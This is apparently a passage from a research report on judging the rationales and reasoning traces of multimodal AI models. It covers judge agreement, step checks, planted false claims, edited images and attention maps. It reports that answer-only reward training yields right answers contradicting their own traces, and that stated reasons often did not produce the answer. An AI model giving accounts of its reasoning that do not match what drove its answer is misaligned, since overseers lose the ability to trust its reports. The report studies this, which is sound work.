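Raising the threshold by 7 points lowered GPT-4's score by almost 18 points and Claude 3 Opus's by 23. The score measures how closely a rationale resembles a reference, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 gave bad reasons for about 40% of its right answers. At the higher threshold, the model trained on white squares in place of the pictures scored slightly above GPT-4, which had the pictures. Training on the dataset teaches a model how the dataset's explanations usually sound, and five examples did much the same for GPT-4.

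The references may also favor GPT-4, because it drafted many of them before experts edited them. Similarity scores are an especially poor guide to quality on VCR. When Kayser and colleagues compared ten automatic measures with their workers' ratings, the best measure had a correlation of only 0.138 on VCR rationales, where 1 would mean that the measure and the workers ranked the rationales identically. They suggest that VCR's explanations are generally more complex or speculative than those in VQA-X, another of e-ViL's three datasets, so there are more ways to explain the same answer.

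Saakyan and colleagues therefore also had people review the explanations. The common faults were hallucination (details that aren't in the picture) and incomplete or unsound reasoning. These resemble the faults that e-ViL's workers marked in explanations for VCR.

### How far human judges agree

A rate of valid rationales is only as stable as the judgements behind it. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

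κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and P_e is the share expected if each judge answered at random while keeping the same overall rate of yes and no. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the 300 rationales above, GPT-6 Astra and the human majority agreed 86% of the time. Since both accepted most rationales, they would agree 76% of the time by chance, so κ is only about 0.41.

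In Lee and colleagues' study, the three authors who labelled rationales agreed more on whether a rationale matched its answer (κ = 0.996) than on whether the picture supported the rationale (κ = 0.68). Judging whether a rationale matches its answer requires only the text, but checking it against the picture involves claims about mood and symbolism, on which judges can reasonably differ.

Choosing the better of two rationales isn't necessarily easier. In the comparison by Ayyubi and colleagues, the three judges individually preferred the jointly trained version 69, 71 and 62 times out of 100, but a majority of them preferred it 80 times. These counts mean that all three agreed on at most 62 of the 100 questions. The 80% makes the preference look stronger than it was for any one judge.

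Annotators can also reach high agreement by working out a common standard. Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, had two annotators rate explanations of internet memes, and their agreement was κ = 0.79. One was the study's first author and the other was a student assistant, and they discussed their ratings after the first 15 of the 90 memes. Two people can therefore apply the same criteria consistently, but other readers might apply them differently.

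In the study by Lee and colleagues, judgments about which answers are right are probably less certain than judgments about which rationales are grounded. Four people gave each picture a persuasion score from 0 to 10, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.15. Lee and colleagues then converted the scores to votes and kept only pictures on which at least 75% of the votes agreed, which raised alpha to 0.50.

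### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Zhou and colleagues asked eight models to label whether memes contained figurative meaning, such as sarcasm or metaphor, and to explain each label. Annotators rated the explanations on seven criteria, including whether they fit the label, captured the poster's meaning and avoided invented details.

Two of the memes had the official label "not sarcastic". Gemma-27B labeled one sarcastic because it seemed to mock people's continued enthusiasm for something that never changes. Qwen-72B labeled the other sarcastic because it seemed to make fun of age limits on simple pleasures. Both annotators agreed or strongly agreed that the explanations met all seven criteria. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a minority interpretation is not necessarily an error. They do not report how often annotators approved explanations for answers that contradicted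 the official label.

The same study found the reverse with a meme that shows water spilling away before it reaches a glass, as a metaphor for failing to absorb information. All eight models correctly labelled it as metaphorical, but they missed the spill and took the meme to be about how people absorb information. The label was easy to get right because the models tended to find figurative meaning in almost any meme. A model can give the correct yes-or-no label while misunderstanding the metaphor.

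Some ways of judging rationales exclude defensible alternative answers. e-ViL discarded the ratings of workers who answered the question incorrectly. This screens out careless workers, but also people who understood the scene differently and might have accepted another answer. e-ViL also treats every explanation of a wrong answer as false, so the two rules together leave it no way to detect a case like the two sarcastic memes.

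Lee and colleagues also tested two of the trained models on 246 picture-message pairs with no clearly right answer, on which the four human raters were evenly split. On these pairs, 87.2% of Qwen's rationales were grounded, compared with 86.0% on the ordinary test. For Gemma, the figures were 76.8% and 78.1%. In both tests, at least 98% of each model's rationales were consistent with its answers.

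The models could therefore support an answer about equally well whether or not people agreed on the correct one. The main test left out these evenly split pairs, but agreement on the pairs it kept was only moderate. Some of the 19.9% of cases with a wrong answer and a valid rationale are probably reasonable minority opinions, and the others are mistakes that the models defended with accurate descriptions of the picture.

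## Checking each step of the reasoning that newer models write

Many newer models write several sentences of reasoning before they answer, and a single verdict on the whole trace can hide where it went wrong. Researchers therefore split the trace into steps and check them one at a time. For the robbery picture, an invented trace might read:

1. Person1 is pointing a gun at person2.
2. There is a vault behind them.
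3. Banks have vaults, so this is probably a bank.
4. Person1 is therefore robbing the bank.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the picture, so a judge compares them with it. Steps 3 and 4 draw conclusions, so the judge checks whether each one follows from the steps before it. The judge also compares the trace's conclusion with the answer the model gave. If the picture shows no vault, step 2 is false even though the logic is sound. In another case, the trace may be correct but not support the model's answer, because the model chose the one about a personal grudge.

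Several studies call a step "faithful" if it is true of the picture, which is different from whether the step influenced the answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, call the first perceptual faithfulness and the second behavioral faithfulness. In one of their examples, a model wrongly described a bicycle as yellow, probably because of a yellow bus nearby, and then answered "yellow", consistent with its reasoning. Step checks can catch this kind of error, but they can't show whether a step influenced the answer. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tests that by inserting false statements into traces.

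### Misread pictures behind right answers

In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) checked traces by hand, using 150 picture puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Of these, 135 came from the benchmark LogicVista and 15 from MathVista, another benchmark. The puzzles involve shapes and patterns, not people, so they are far from visual commonsense. Kanade and Ganu chose them because they require little outside knowledge.

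Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model Kanade and Ganu tested, solving 41% of the puzzles. They read its responses and marked each error as one of perception, reasoning or arithmetic. Of the responses with the right answer, 29.0% contained a perception error and only 54.8% had no errors of any type.

These percentages match 18 and 34 out of 62 correct responses, and 62 is 41% of 150. If those are the counts, 28 of the correct responses (45%) contained at least one error, and 10 of those 28 contained only reasoning or arithmetic errors. Correct responses with a perception error then make up 12% of all 150 puzzles, and correct responses with any error make up 19%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the 29.0% runs from 19% to 41%.

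Some of these right answers were probably lucky, since the model missed most of the puzzles. In other cases it may have misread a detail that didn't affect the solution. Among the wrong answers, errors in reading the picture and errors in reasoning were equally common.

### Any faulty step or a faulty main reason

In the 45% figure, a trace is faulty if it contains any error. A more lenient rule would count a trace as faulty only if its main reason is wrong.

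Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and each trace has five steps that describe the picture. In 60 traces, every step is true. In 25, one step gets an unimportant detail wrong, such as the color of the robber's jacket. In the other 15, one step gets the main reason wrong, for example by citing a vault that isn't in the picture. Under the strict rule, 40% of the traces are wrong, and under the lenient rule, 15% are. A researcher who counted steps instead of traces would report that 40 of 500 steps, or 8%, were false.

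Under the strict rule, the rate also depends on how much a model writes. If each step has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, the share of traces with at least one false step among *k* is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each step independently has an 8% chance of being wrong, the chance that a trace contains at least one error is 22% for 3 steps, 57% for 10 and 81% for 20. A model that writes long traces will therefore look worse by this measure than one that writes short ones, even if its individual steps are just as reliable.

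### Human-written reasoning and biased judges

A reasoning trace is easier to judge when there is a correct one to compare it with. For *VERIFY*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected 600 visual puzzles, mainly from China's civil service exam. Like the IQ puzzles, these are about abstract shapes. Three annotators wrote out the reasoning for each puzzle and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers had first tried using models to draft the reasoning, but the models rarely got it right.

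Bi and colleagues score the final choice and the reasoning trace separately. They divide each trace into recognition (finding the relevant visual elements), abstraction (finding the pattern) and deduction (applying the pattern to choose an answer). A language model then compares each part with the human version.

The researchers found right answers with wrong reasoning and wrong answers after correct reasoning, but did not report how often either occurred. The seven models they tested, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose the right option only 17.7% to 21.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A right answer on this test is therefore almost no evidence of good reasoning. Models that did well on recognition also tended to do well on abstraction, but the link between abstraction and deduction was weaker, so a model could evidently find the pattern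 and still pick the wrong option.

Before settling on this method, Bi and colleagues tested whether models could judge a whole trace. Three models gave each of o1's traces for 40 puzzles a score out of 10 for how well it matched the human reasoning, once with the final choice shown and once with it hidden. For comparison, they also scored the original human reasoning against two expanded versions of itself. The table averages the scores over these two versions.

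| Judge | o1, choice shown | o1, choice hidden | Human, choice shown | Human, choice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 7.73 | 6.60 | 8.58 | 7.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 8.23 | 7.95 | 8.73 | 8.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.10 | 8.28 | 9.15 | 9.63 |

The two DeepSeek judges scored o1's traces higher when shown its final choice, even though 34 of the 40 choices were wrong. Bi and colleagues suspect that a final choice makes the reasoning seem more complete. They describe this as a general bias of model judges, but Llama 3.3 scored the traces slightly lower when shown the choice.

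They also conclude that the judges were too generous, because o1 got only 6 of the 40 puzzles right. That score alone doesn't show generosity, since a trace can match most of the human reasoning and still end in the wrong answer. Better evidence is that the human reasoning scored only 0.5 to 1.4 points higher than o1's. This gap was wider for all three judges when the answer was hidden, which is a reason to hide it from judges scoring the steps.

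Disagreement between judges can itself be informative, and *VERDICT* (2026) uses it when checking steps from several perspectives.

### Checking descriptions against the picture

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning traces misdescribe the picture on three sets of general image questions (MMEvalPro, MMVP and HallusionBench). These questions are closer to visual commonsense than pattern puzzles are, but they mostly test what a picture shows, not why people in it act as they do.

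The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first describes the picture. It then labels each sentence of the trace as perception or reasoning, and each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the picture. The main measure is the unfaithful perception rate:

UPR = unfaithful perception sentences / all perception sentences

In one example, a model had to say which of two solutions contains more solute. In its trace, it counted five particles in solution A and four in solution B, then concluded that A has more. The two counts are perception sentences, and one is wrong, so the UPR for this trace is 50%.

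To test the judge, Uppaal and colleagues had two of the study's authors mark 300 traces. The traces averaged 5.7 steps, of which about 3.3 were perception steps and 0.6 were unfaithful. The judge's counts correlated strongly with the human counts for perception steps (0.93) but less strongly for unfaithful steps (0.69). Because the comparison uses counts per trace, the judge and a person could mark the same number of steps as unfaithful but choose different ones.

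The table shows the results before and after a correction method.

| Model and test | UPR | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
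| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

Before correction, accuracy did not reliably indicate how well the traces described the pictures. On MMVP, the most accurate of the four models had the highest UPR and the least accurate had the lowest. ThinkLite-VL had its lowest UPR on the test where it got the fewest answers right.

The MMVP scores also suggest that wrong answers often follow accurate descriptions. ThinkLite-VL answered 65% of these questions incorrectly, but only 8.4% of its perception sentences were unfaithful. If its traces averaged about 3.3 perception sentences, as in the human check, at most 28% of the traces contained an unfaithful one. The model would then have answered at least 37% of all the questions incorrectly without writing any description that the judge considered false. Some of these traces may still have left out the crucial detail, or the judge may have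 missed an error.

The correction method uses a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find the first unfaithful sentence in a trace. The original model rewrites that sentence, with up to three attempts, and then continues from there. The detector has more lenient instructions than the judge and is meant to ignore minor or irrelevant errors. Of the 5,532 sentences it flagged, the models fixed 2,096 on the first attempt and 1,219 on the next two, but 2,217 (40%) remained unfaithful.

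Uppaal and colleagues suggest that more accurate descriptions improve the answers, but accuracy didn't always rise. When they replaced the detector with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ThinkLite-VL's UPR on MMVP fell from 8.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy also dropped, from 35.0% to 32.0%. The gains with Claude may come partly from hints, because telling the model that a sentence is wrong can reveal the answer to a question about that detail. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own sentences, its UPR fell only to 6.5% and its accuracy fell to 33.3%.

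Li, Xu and colleagues check only whether the objects named in each reasoning step appear in the picture. They score each object by combining an estimate of whether it is present anywhere in the picture (weighted 0.7) with an estimate of whether a detector can locate it (weighted 0.3). They raise combined scores above 0.6 to 1, lower those below 0.4 to 0, and leave the rest unchanged. They then average the scores over the objects in each step, and average those results over the steps.

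On general image questions, three models' ordinary traces averaged 46% to 48% on this measure, while Uppaal and colleagues' UPRs imply that 78% to 93% of perception sentences were accurate. The models, questions and definitions all differ. An object check can miss a wrong color, and it could penalize a correct statement that there are no cars in the picture.

### Why rewarding only the answer can spoil the trace

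Many reasoning models learn through a method called GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, and each response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push for response *i* is

A_i = (R_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

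Suppose a model writes eight responses and five have the right answer. Training scores each of those five +0.77 and each of the other three −1.29. A response with the right answer gets the full +0.77 even if that answer contradicts its own trace. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the model derived −11 in its trace but answered 10. If 10 is correct, training reinforces the whole response, including the contradiction.

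Jia and colleagues measured this on 2,500 questions, mostly from mathematics and college exams, so their task is also far from visual commonsense. A judge model extracted each reasoning trace's conclusion and compared it with the final answer. All versions started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last two columns are calculated from their scores.

| Training reward | Right answers | Right with consistent trace | Right with inconsistent trace | Inconsistent share of right answers |
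|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% | 12% |
| Answer and step scores | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Answer and trace score | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Answer and trace ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% | 2% |

Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but the share of responses with a right answer and an inconsistent trace rose by 4.5 points, so almost none of the net gain came from right answers supported by their reasoning. By the end of this training, 19% of all responses were inconsistent, which means about 13% of all questions had a wrong answer and an inconsistent trace. Some of those traces may have reached the right answer before the model gave a different one.

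The ranking method worked best. A judge compares all the responses that reached the right answer and ranks their reasoning traces. With four such responses, the best gets a bonus of 0.5, two tied in the middle get no bonus, and the worst loses 0.5. Even the worst keeps a total reward of 0.5, so a right answer with poor reasoning still earns more than a wrong answer, which gets 0. The judge can't see the picture, so it can penalize contradictions but can't directly check descriptions of the picture.

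*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) studied a task much closer to visual commonsense. Each question comes with a first-person video of an everyday activity and asks what the person filming should do next to reach a goal. The correct answer is what that person did next, and the wrong options are other actions from the same video.

After answer-only training, one model's reasoning trace suggested moving a golf ball to the tee, but its answer was to hit the ball with the club. GPT-4.1 judged whether each trace adequately supported its answer. The table shows accuracy on the hardest questions, which involve unfamiliar tasks and places, and the consistency rate, which is the share of traces judged to support their answers.

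| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Right answers, hardest level | Consistent traces |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.3% | – |
| Ordinary GRPO | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Reward if a second model reaches the right answer from the trace | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 53.4% | 82.4% |

Chen and colleagues say that ordinary GRPO often makes traces less consistent. The 57.9% figure shows that a large share of traces failed to support their answers, but showing a decline would require a rate from before training.

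They blame both the reward and the drift penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from its original behavior. Because a trace is much longer than an answer, the penalty falls mostly on the trace, so the model can learn to change its answer while writing roughly the same trace as before. Removing the penalty raised consistency by 12 points, which supports this explanation.

GRPO-CARE removes the penalty and adds a bonus for consistency. A slowly updated copy of the model estimates how likely the model's answer is, given the question and the reasoning trace. A right answer earns the bonus if this probability is close to or above the average for the other selected responses. GRPO-CARE raised accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 6.7 points on the hardest level and by about 4 to 5 points on the two easier levels.

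Consistency alone doesn't make a model accurate, though. The version with the most consistent traces got fewer of the hardest questions right than GRPO-CARE or GRPO without the penalty.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports a similar problem: ordinary GRPO raised accuracy but made reasoning traces agree less with the final answers. To address this, the method shuffles the answer options, has the model answer again from the same trace, and rewards it if the answer stays the same and is correct. This raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on mathematics. In *CORA* (2026), a consistency reward helped more on visual puzzles than on spatial questions, perhaps because the puzzles depend more on intermediate steps.

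### Commercial models from 2025

Most of these experiments used small open models. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Barrios and Jin (2026) also tested GPT-5 and other commercial models, which newer versions have since replaced. Their benchmark, CRYSTAL, has 6,372 questions. Nearly half cover mathematics, about a third cover science, and 12% cover real-world scenes.

Four models drafted reference steps for each question, and a fifth model and a person checked them. A program matches each of the tested model's steps with the most similar unused reference step. Precision is the share of the model's steps that match, and recall is the share of reference steps that the model covers. The last column, calculated for this report, is the model's average number of steps divided by the references' average of 11.6.

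| Model | Right answers | Steps | Precision | Recall | Steps relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 5.3 | 92.5% | 47.9% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 7.6 | 97.8% | 66.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 17.1 | 70.1% | 76.5% | 147% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 47.4% | 4.6 | 97.4% | 41.6% | 40% |

Barrios and Jin interpret high precision with low recall as "cherry-picking", in which models write a few safe steps and leave out the rest. But each written step can match only one reference step, so a model that writes half as many steps as the reference can cover only about half of them. The three GPT models' recall is almost exactly what their shorter traces allow, so it is weak evidence of whether their reasoning was sound.

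The high precision may also be an overestimate. A person checked 100 pairs of steps, chosen to include many difficult ones. The program matched 53 of these pairs, and the person rejected 16 of the matches.

The benchmark still reveals some clear failures. When asked which of three game consoles was smallest, LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small model, correctly chose the middle one but wrote that it was larger than the others. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found a similar fault when it tested 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a spot-the-difference task. Sometimes a model correctly noticed that two pictures differed but misidentified the difference, for example by describing a change of color as a change of position.

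Barrios and Jin also found that answer-only training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 39.9% to 44.3% but lowered its step score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.480 to 0.429. Their alternative reward gives a right answer 0.65 points plus up to 0.35 for matching steps, while a wrong answer with perfect steps gets only 0.105. Used with gradually harder training questions, this reward raised accuracy to 47.5% and the step score to 0.633. Part of the improvement in the step score comes from longer traces, which averaged 5.1 steps instead of 3.7.

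In *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), which uses science and mathematics problems, traces that led to right answers consistently scored higher than those that led to wrong ones. Uppaal and colleagues found a weaker link between steps and answers, possibly because they used different kinds of questions. A long calculation usually fails if one step is wrong, but a model can often answer a multiple-choice question about a picture correctly even if it describes part of the picture wrongly. This is probably true of many visual commonsense questions. For example, a model can recognize a bank robbery from the gun and the vault even if it miscounts the people.

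## Whether the stated reason produced the answer

A plausible rationale may have played no part in producing the answer. Suppose two models answer that the men in the robbery picture are robbing a bank, and both cite the vault. The first inferred its answer from the vault, while the second chose the answer because pointed guns usually mean a robbery, and identified the vault only when generating its rationale. The two rationales are identical, so a judge who checks them against the picture, whether as a whole or step by step, must give both the same verdict. Removing the whole picture, as in the VCR tests, doesn't show which part of it a model uses.

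Researchers have two ways to investigate whether a model's stated reason produced its answer. They can change the picture or the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes too, or they can measure which regions of the picture the model used.

### Planting a false statement in the reasoning

In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (November 2026), the researchers leave the picture unchanged, insert one false sentence at the start of the reasoning trace, and let the model continue from there. In one example, Kimi-VL-A3B correctly calls a cap black when it writes the whole trace itself, but answers "red" when the trace starts by saying the cap is red.

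The 3,000 questions are split equally among photographs of everyday scenes, charts, and mathematics problems shown as images. The researchers tested ten open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download). For each model, they counted only the questions it could evidently handle, meaning those it answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. With a neutral opening sentence about examining the image carefully, the models still answered about 94% to 96% of these questions correctly.

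The table shows how often each model still gave the right answer after the false sentence. In the second column, a written description replaces the photograph, and the questions are those the model could answer from either source.

| Model | Scenes | Scenes described in text | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 84.0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.7% | 96.3% | 80.8% | 92.3% |
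| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.0% | 52.0% | 78.4% | 82.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 57.8% | 92.5% | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 57.2% | 96.9% | 87.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 54.0% | 82.9% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.0% | 92.7% | 56.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.0% | 95.1% | 57.4% | 84.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 19.8% | 88.2% | 40.9% | 61.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16.2% | 61.4% | 38.7% | 50.7% |
| Average | 49.8% | 85.7% | 69.1% | 77.6% |

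On the photographs, the models gave the answer implied by the false sentence 46.0% of the time. Uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain this, because a model recovered only 47.5% of the time on average even on scene questions where it had given the right answer a probability of at least 99% without the sentence. The researchers suggest that scenes are harder than charts because a wrong color is as believable as the right one, while a false value clashes with the numbers printed on the chart.

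A high recovery rate is good for accuracy but not a sign of faithfulness. When a model adopts the false answer, the false sentence in its trace evidently influenced that answer, whereas a recovered answer came from something else. A model that ignored everything it wrote would recover every time, even though its trace would not explain any of its answers.

In the recoveries, therefore, the answer can be right while the rationale is wrong. Claude and Gemini each sorted a sample of 3,000 traces, of which 1,996 led to the right answer. By Claude's count, 61% of those 1,996 used the true fact without mentioning the false sentence, only 21% pointed out the mistake, and 14% built on the false claim in the trace but still gave the right answer. Gemini's counts were similar (55%, 26% and 14%).

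A program also compared the answer stated in each trace with the final answer. In 742 (25%) of the 2,914 cases where the trace settled on the false answer, the final answer was right, typically because the model started again after the trace and answered from the picture. The model switched from the right answer in the trace to the false one at the end only 22 times. Both counts are minimums because only about a third of the traces stated an answer explicitly.

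These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, where the model writes its own first sentence and will often get it right. Recovery rates also depend on the wording and position of the planted claim. On a subset of the scene questions, moving the claim from the trace to the user's prompt raised Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery rate from 17% to 64% but lowered Gemma-4-26B's from 84% to 37%.

The researchers tested whether the failures happen because the false sentence makes a model stop using the image. These models divide an image into patches, and attention weights control how much each word draws on each patch. In four models, traces that ended in the false answer gave the image almost as much attention as traces that ended in the right one. The difference was clear in only 3 of 12 comparisons, where the recovered traces gave the image 30% to 36% more attention. When the researchers increased attention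 to the image in two models, recovery rates changed by −2.7 to +4.7 points.

Training worked much better. InternVL3.5-8B recovered on 61.1% of held-out questions before training and 88.4% after training on traces that check a false claim and correct it. A control version trained on the same questions with true opening sentences reached 69.6%. The model could learn to check its statements against the picture, but its original training had not taught it to do so reliably.

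### Changing the evidence in the picture

*VFaith* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) kept the question and its options but changed the picture. Models first listed the visual details that decide the answer and proposed an edit that would make another option right. OpenAI's image editor GPT-Image-1 then made the edit, and people checked the result. One edit replaces the statue of Christ above Rio de Janeiro with the Statue of Liberty and leaves the rest of the landscape unchanged.

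The test has 664 questions if you add up its categories, though the paper's text gives the total as 644. One category covers real-world common sense. The last column below shows the share of questions on which a model repeated its old answer, among those it got right before the edit and wrong after it.

| Model | Common sense, original → edited | All questions, original → edited | Old answer repeated |
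|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.9% → 76.9% | 89.0% → 82.8% | 86.4% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 88.2% → 74.4% | 85.4% → 78.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% → 71.0% | 81.5% → 75.6% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.7% → 66.8% | 75.6% → 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78.2% → 67.6% | 77.0% → 69.9% | 79.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 83.2% → 60.9% | 78.3% → 60.4% | 80.5% |

Every model in the table lost more accuracy on common sense than on the test as a whole. When an edit to the picture caused an error, the model usually kept the answer that had been right for the original. That answer evidently had not depended on the decisive detail as it should have, even if the model gave a good reason for it.

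Yu and colleagues suspect that models remember similar questions from training. The models may instead miss the edit. On 91 separate questions about the changed details, Seed1.5-VL scored 50.5%, the highest in the table's group, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.8%. A model that misses the new statue has no basis for changing its answer, whether or not it remembers the question.

The test also doesn't check stated reasons directly, because it scores only answers. The models that helped build the test supplied the decisive details, and the model being tested might have cited something else. If its answer changes correctly, the edit mattered, but its explanation may have left that detail out. The method of Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar comes closer to testing the stated reason, because it edits the details that a model's own explanation cites.

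*SPD-Faith Bench* uses 3,000 pairs of pictures that differ in the color, presence or position of objects. General knowledge helps little, since a model can't tell which cup has moved from knowing what kitchens look like. For pairs with a single difference, the researchers asked each model both whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones.

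Some models showed the opposite change, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose rate fell from 23.0% to 12.2%. A model that misses a difference entirely can consistently say that the pictures are the same, so this drop need not mean that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned better about hard pairs.

On picture pairs with several differences, GLM-4.5V detected a difference 92.5% of the time but scored 58.3% on whether its reasoning matched the actual differences. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 79.7% and 40.4%. The reasoning score compares the text with the pictures, so it is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. Part of the gap may arise because describing several changes is harder than detecting that something changed.

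The researchers used attention maps to find out why the models failed and identified two patterns. In the first, the model pays almost no attention to the changed region, so it misses the change and apparently guesses. In the second, it attends to the right region but fails to use the information there and describes the wrong change.

*Right Answers with Wrong Rationales* attributes the failures to see partly to the model attending less to the image as it writes. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, models kept attending to the image and still gave false answers, but those errors look more like the second pattern, so the two findings may not conflict. A correction method that strengthened attention to the image and made two other changes raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning score only from 29.5% to 33.7%. Because the method made these changes together, the gain can't show how much of the problem was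 attention.

### Measuring which regions the model attends to

*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026), published in November, used attention to measure directly whether models draw on the right parts of a picture. Its dataset has 1,000 images and 3,011 concepts, which range from colors and textures to objects, actions and spatial relations. Each concept in an image is matched to a marked region that shows it. More than half of the 31,433 marked regions come from existing datasets. Software proposed the others, and a proposal counted only if at least two of three models chose it. When people checked 500 of these decisions, 82.6% of their ratings were favorable.

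Each model under test receives an image and a caption that mentions the marked concepts. GPT-5.4 wrote the captions, and every model gets the same ones, so that a model can't raise its score by mentioning only easy things. The evidence map for a concept then gives each image patch *p* the score

S(p) = (1 / (L · H · |T|)) · Σ α(l, h, t, p)

Here α is the attention weight from word piece *t* to patch *p* in layer *l* and attention head *h* (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer). S(p) is the average of these weights over all L layers, all H heads in each layer, and the set T of word pieces that make up the concept. If a caption mentions a vault, the patches that receive the most attention from the word "vault" score highest.

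Chen and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image and compare it with the marked region in two ways. Pointing accuracy is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the region. Average precision ranks all the pixels by score and rewards maps that put the region's pixels near the top:

AP = Σ_k (R(k) − R(k−1)) · P(k)

P(k) is the share of the top *k* pixels that lie in the region, and R(k) is the share of the region that those *k* pixels cover. Suppose the region has two pixels, and the map ranks them first and fourth. The first pixel covers half the region at rank 1, where P is 1, and the second covers the other half at rank 4, where P is 2/4. The average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, and the pointing is correct.

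InternVL3.5-14B had the highest average precision, 31.2%, and InternVL3.5-38B had the highest pointing accuracy, 38.7%. Random maps scored 5.8% for average precision and 5.7% for pointing accuracy. The table gives InternVL3.5-14B's results by type of concept.

| Type of concept | Average precision | Random | Pointing accuracy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors and edges | 39.2% | 4.0% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
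| Textures, materials and shapes | 17.7% | 1.9% | 21.6% | 1.8% |
| Objects and parts | 36.9% | 5.0% | 45.5% | 4.9% |
| Actions and spatial relations | 34.2% | 17.7% | 39.9% | 17.3% |

The model improved least on chance for actions and relations, which matter most for visual commonsense. Its average precision on them was about twice the random score, compared with about seven times for objects. Feelings may be missing from the vocabulary altogether. The paper gives "happy" as an example of a concept excluded as not visual, although the instructions for the models that filtered the vocabulary describe happiness as visible in a facial expression.

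Although pointing accuracy was 38.7%, some of the other 61% of the concepts may still have had support. The models were processing a caption they had not written, which may mention things they would have missed. When eight models wrote their own captions, average pointing accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.8%, partly because models tend to mention what they recognize. The maps also average over all layers, including the last ones, where attention matches the marked regions much less closely than in the middle layers.

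This method requires access to a model's attention weights. Chen and colleagues tested only open-weight models, the largest with 38 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

### Whether attention shows what caused the output

The main objection to attention maps is that attention may not show what caused an output. Chen and colleagues accept that a model can attend to a region without using it, or use evidence that the map doesn't capture, so they limit their claims to how well attention matches the marked regions. They reply that the weakness is in the method of extracting the maps, and that researchers can use the same marked regions to score any other method, including future ones that measure causes.

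This is a good defense of the dataset but a weaker defense of the 31.2% figure. Chen and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM, which traces how sensitive the output is to each part of the image, and LogitLens, which reads word predictions from the model's internal representation of each image patch. The highest average precision was 19.9% with Grad-CAM and 17.0% with LogitLens, and neither came from InternVL3.5-14B. The scores and the models' ranking therefore both depend on the method.

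"Right Answers with Wrong Rationales" uses attention as its main measure because attention matched the marked regions best. This is the wrong test for finding out what a model used. If a model relied on the wrong region, an accurate method would produce a map that matches the marked region poorly. Choosing the method with the best match could therefore hide the failures that the benchmark is meant to find.

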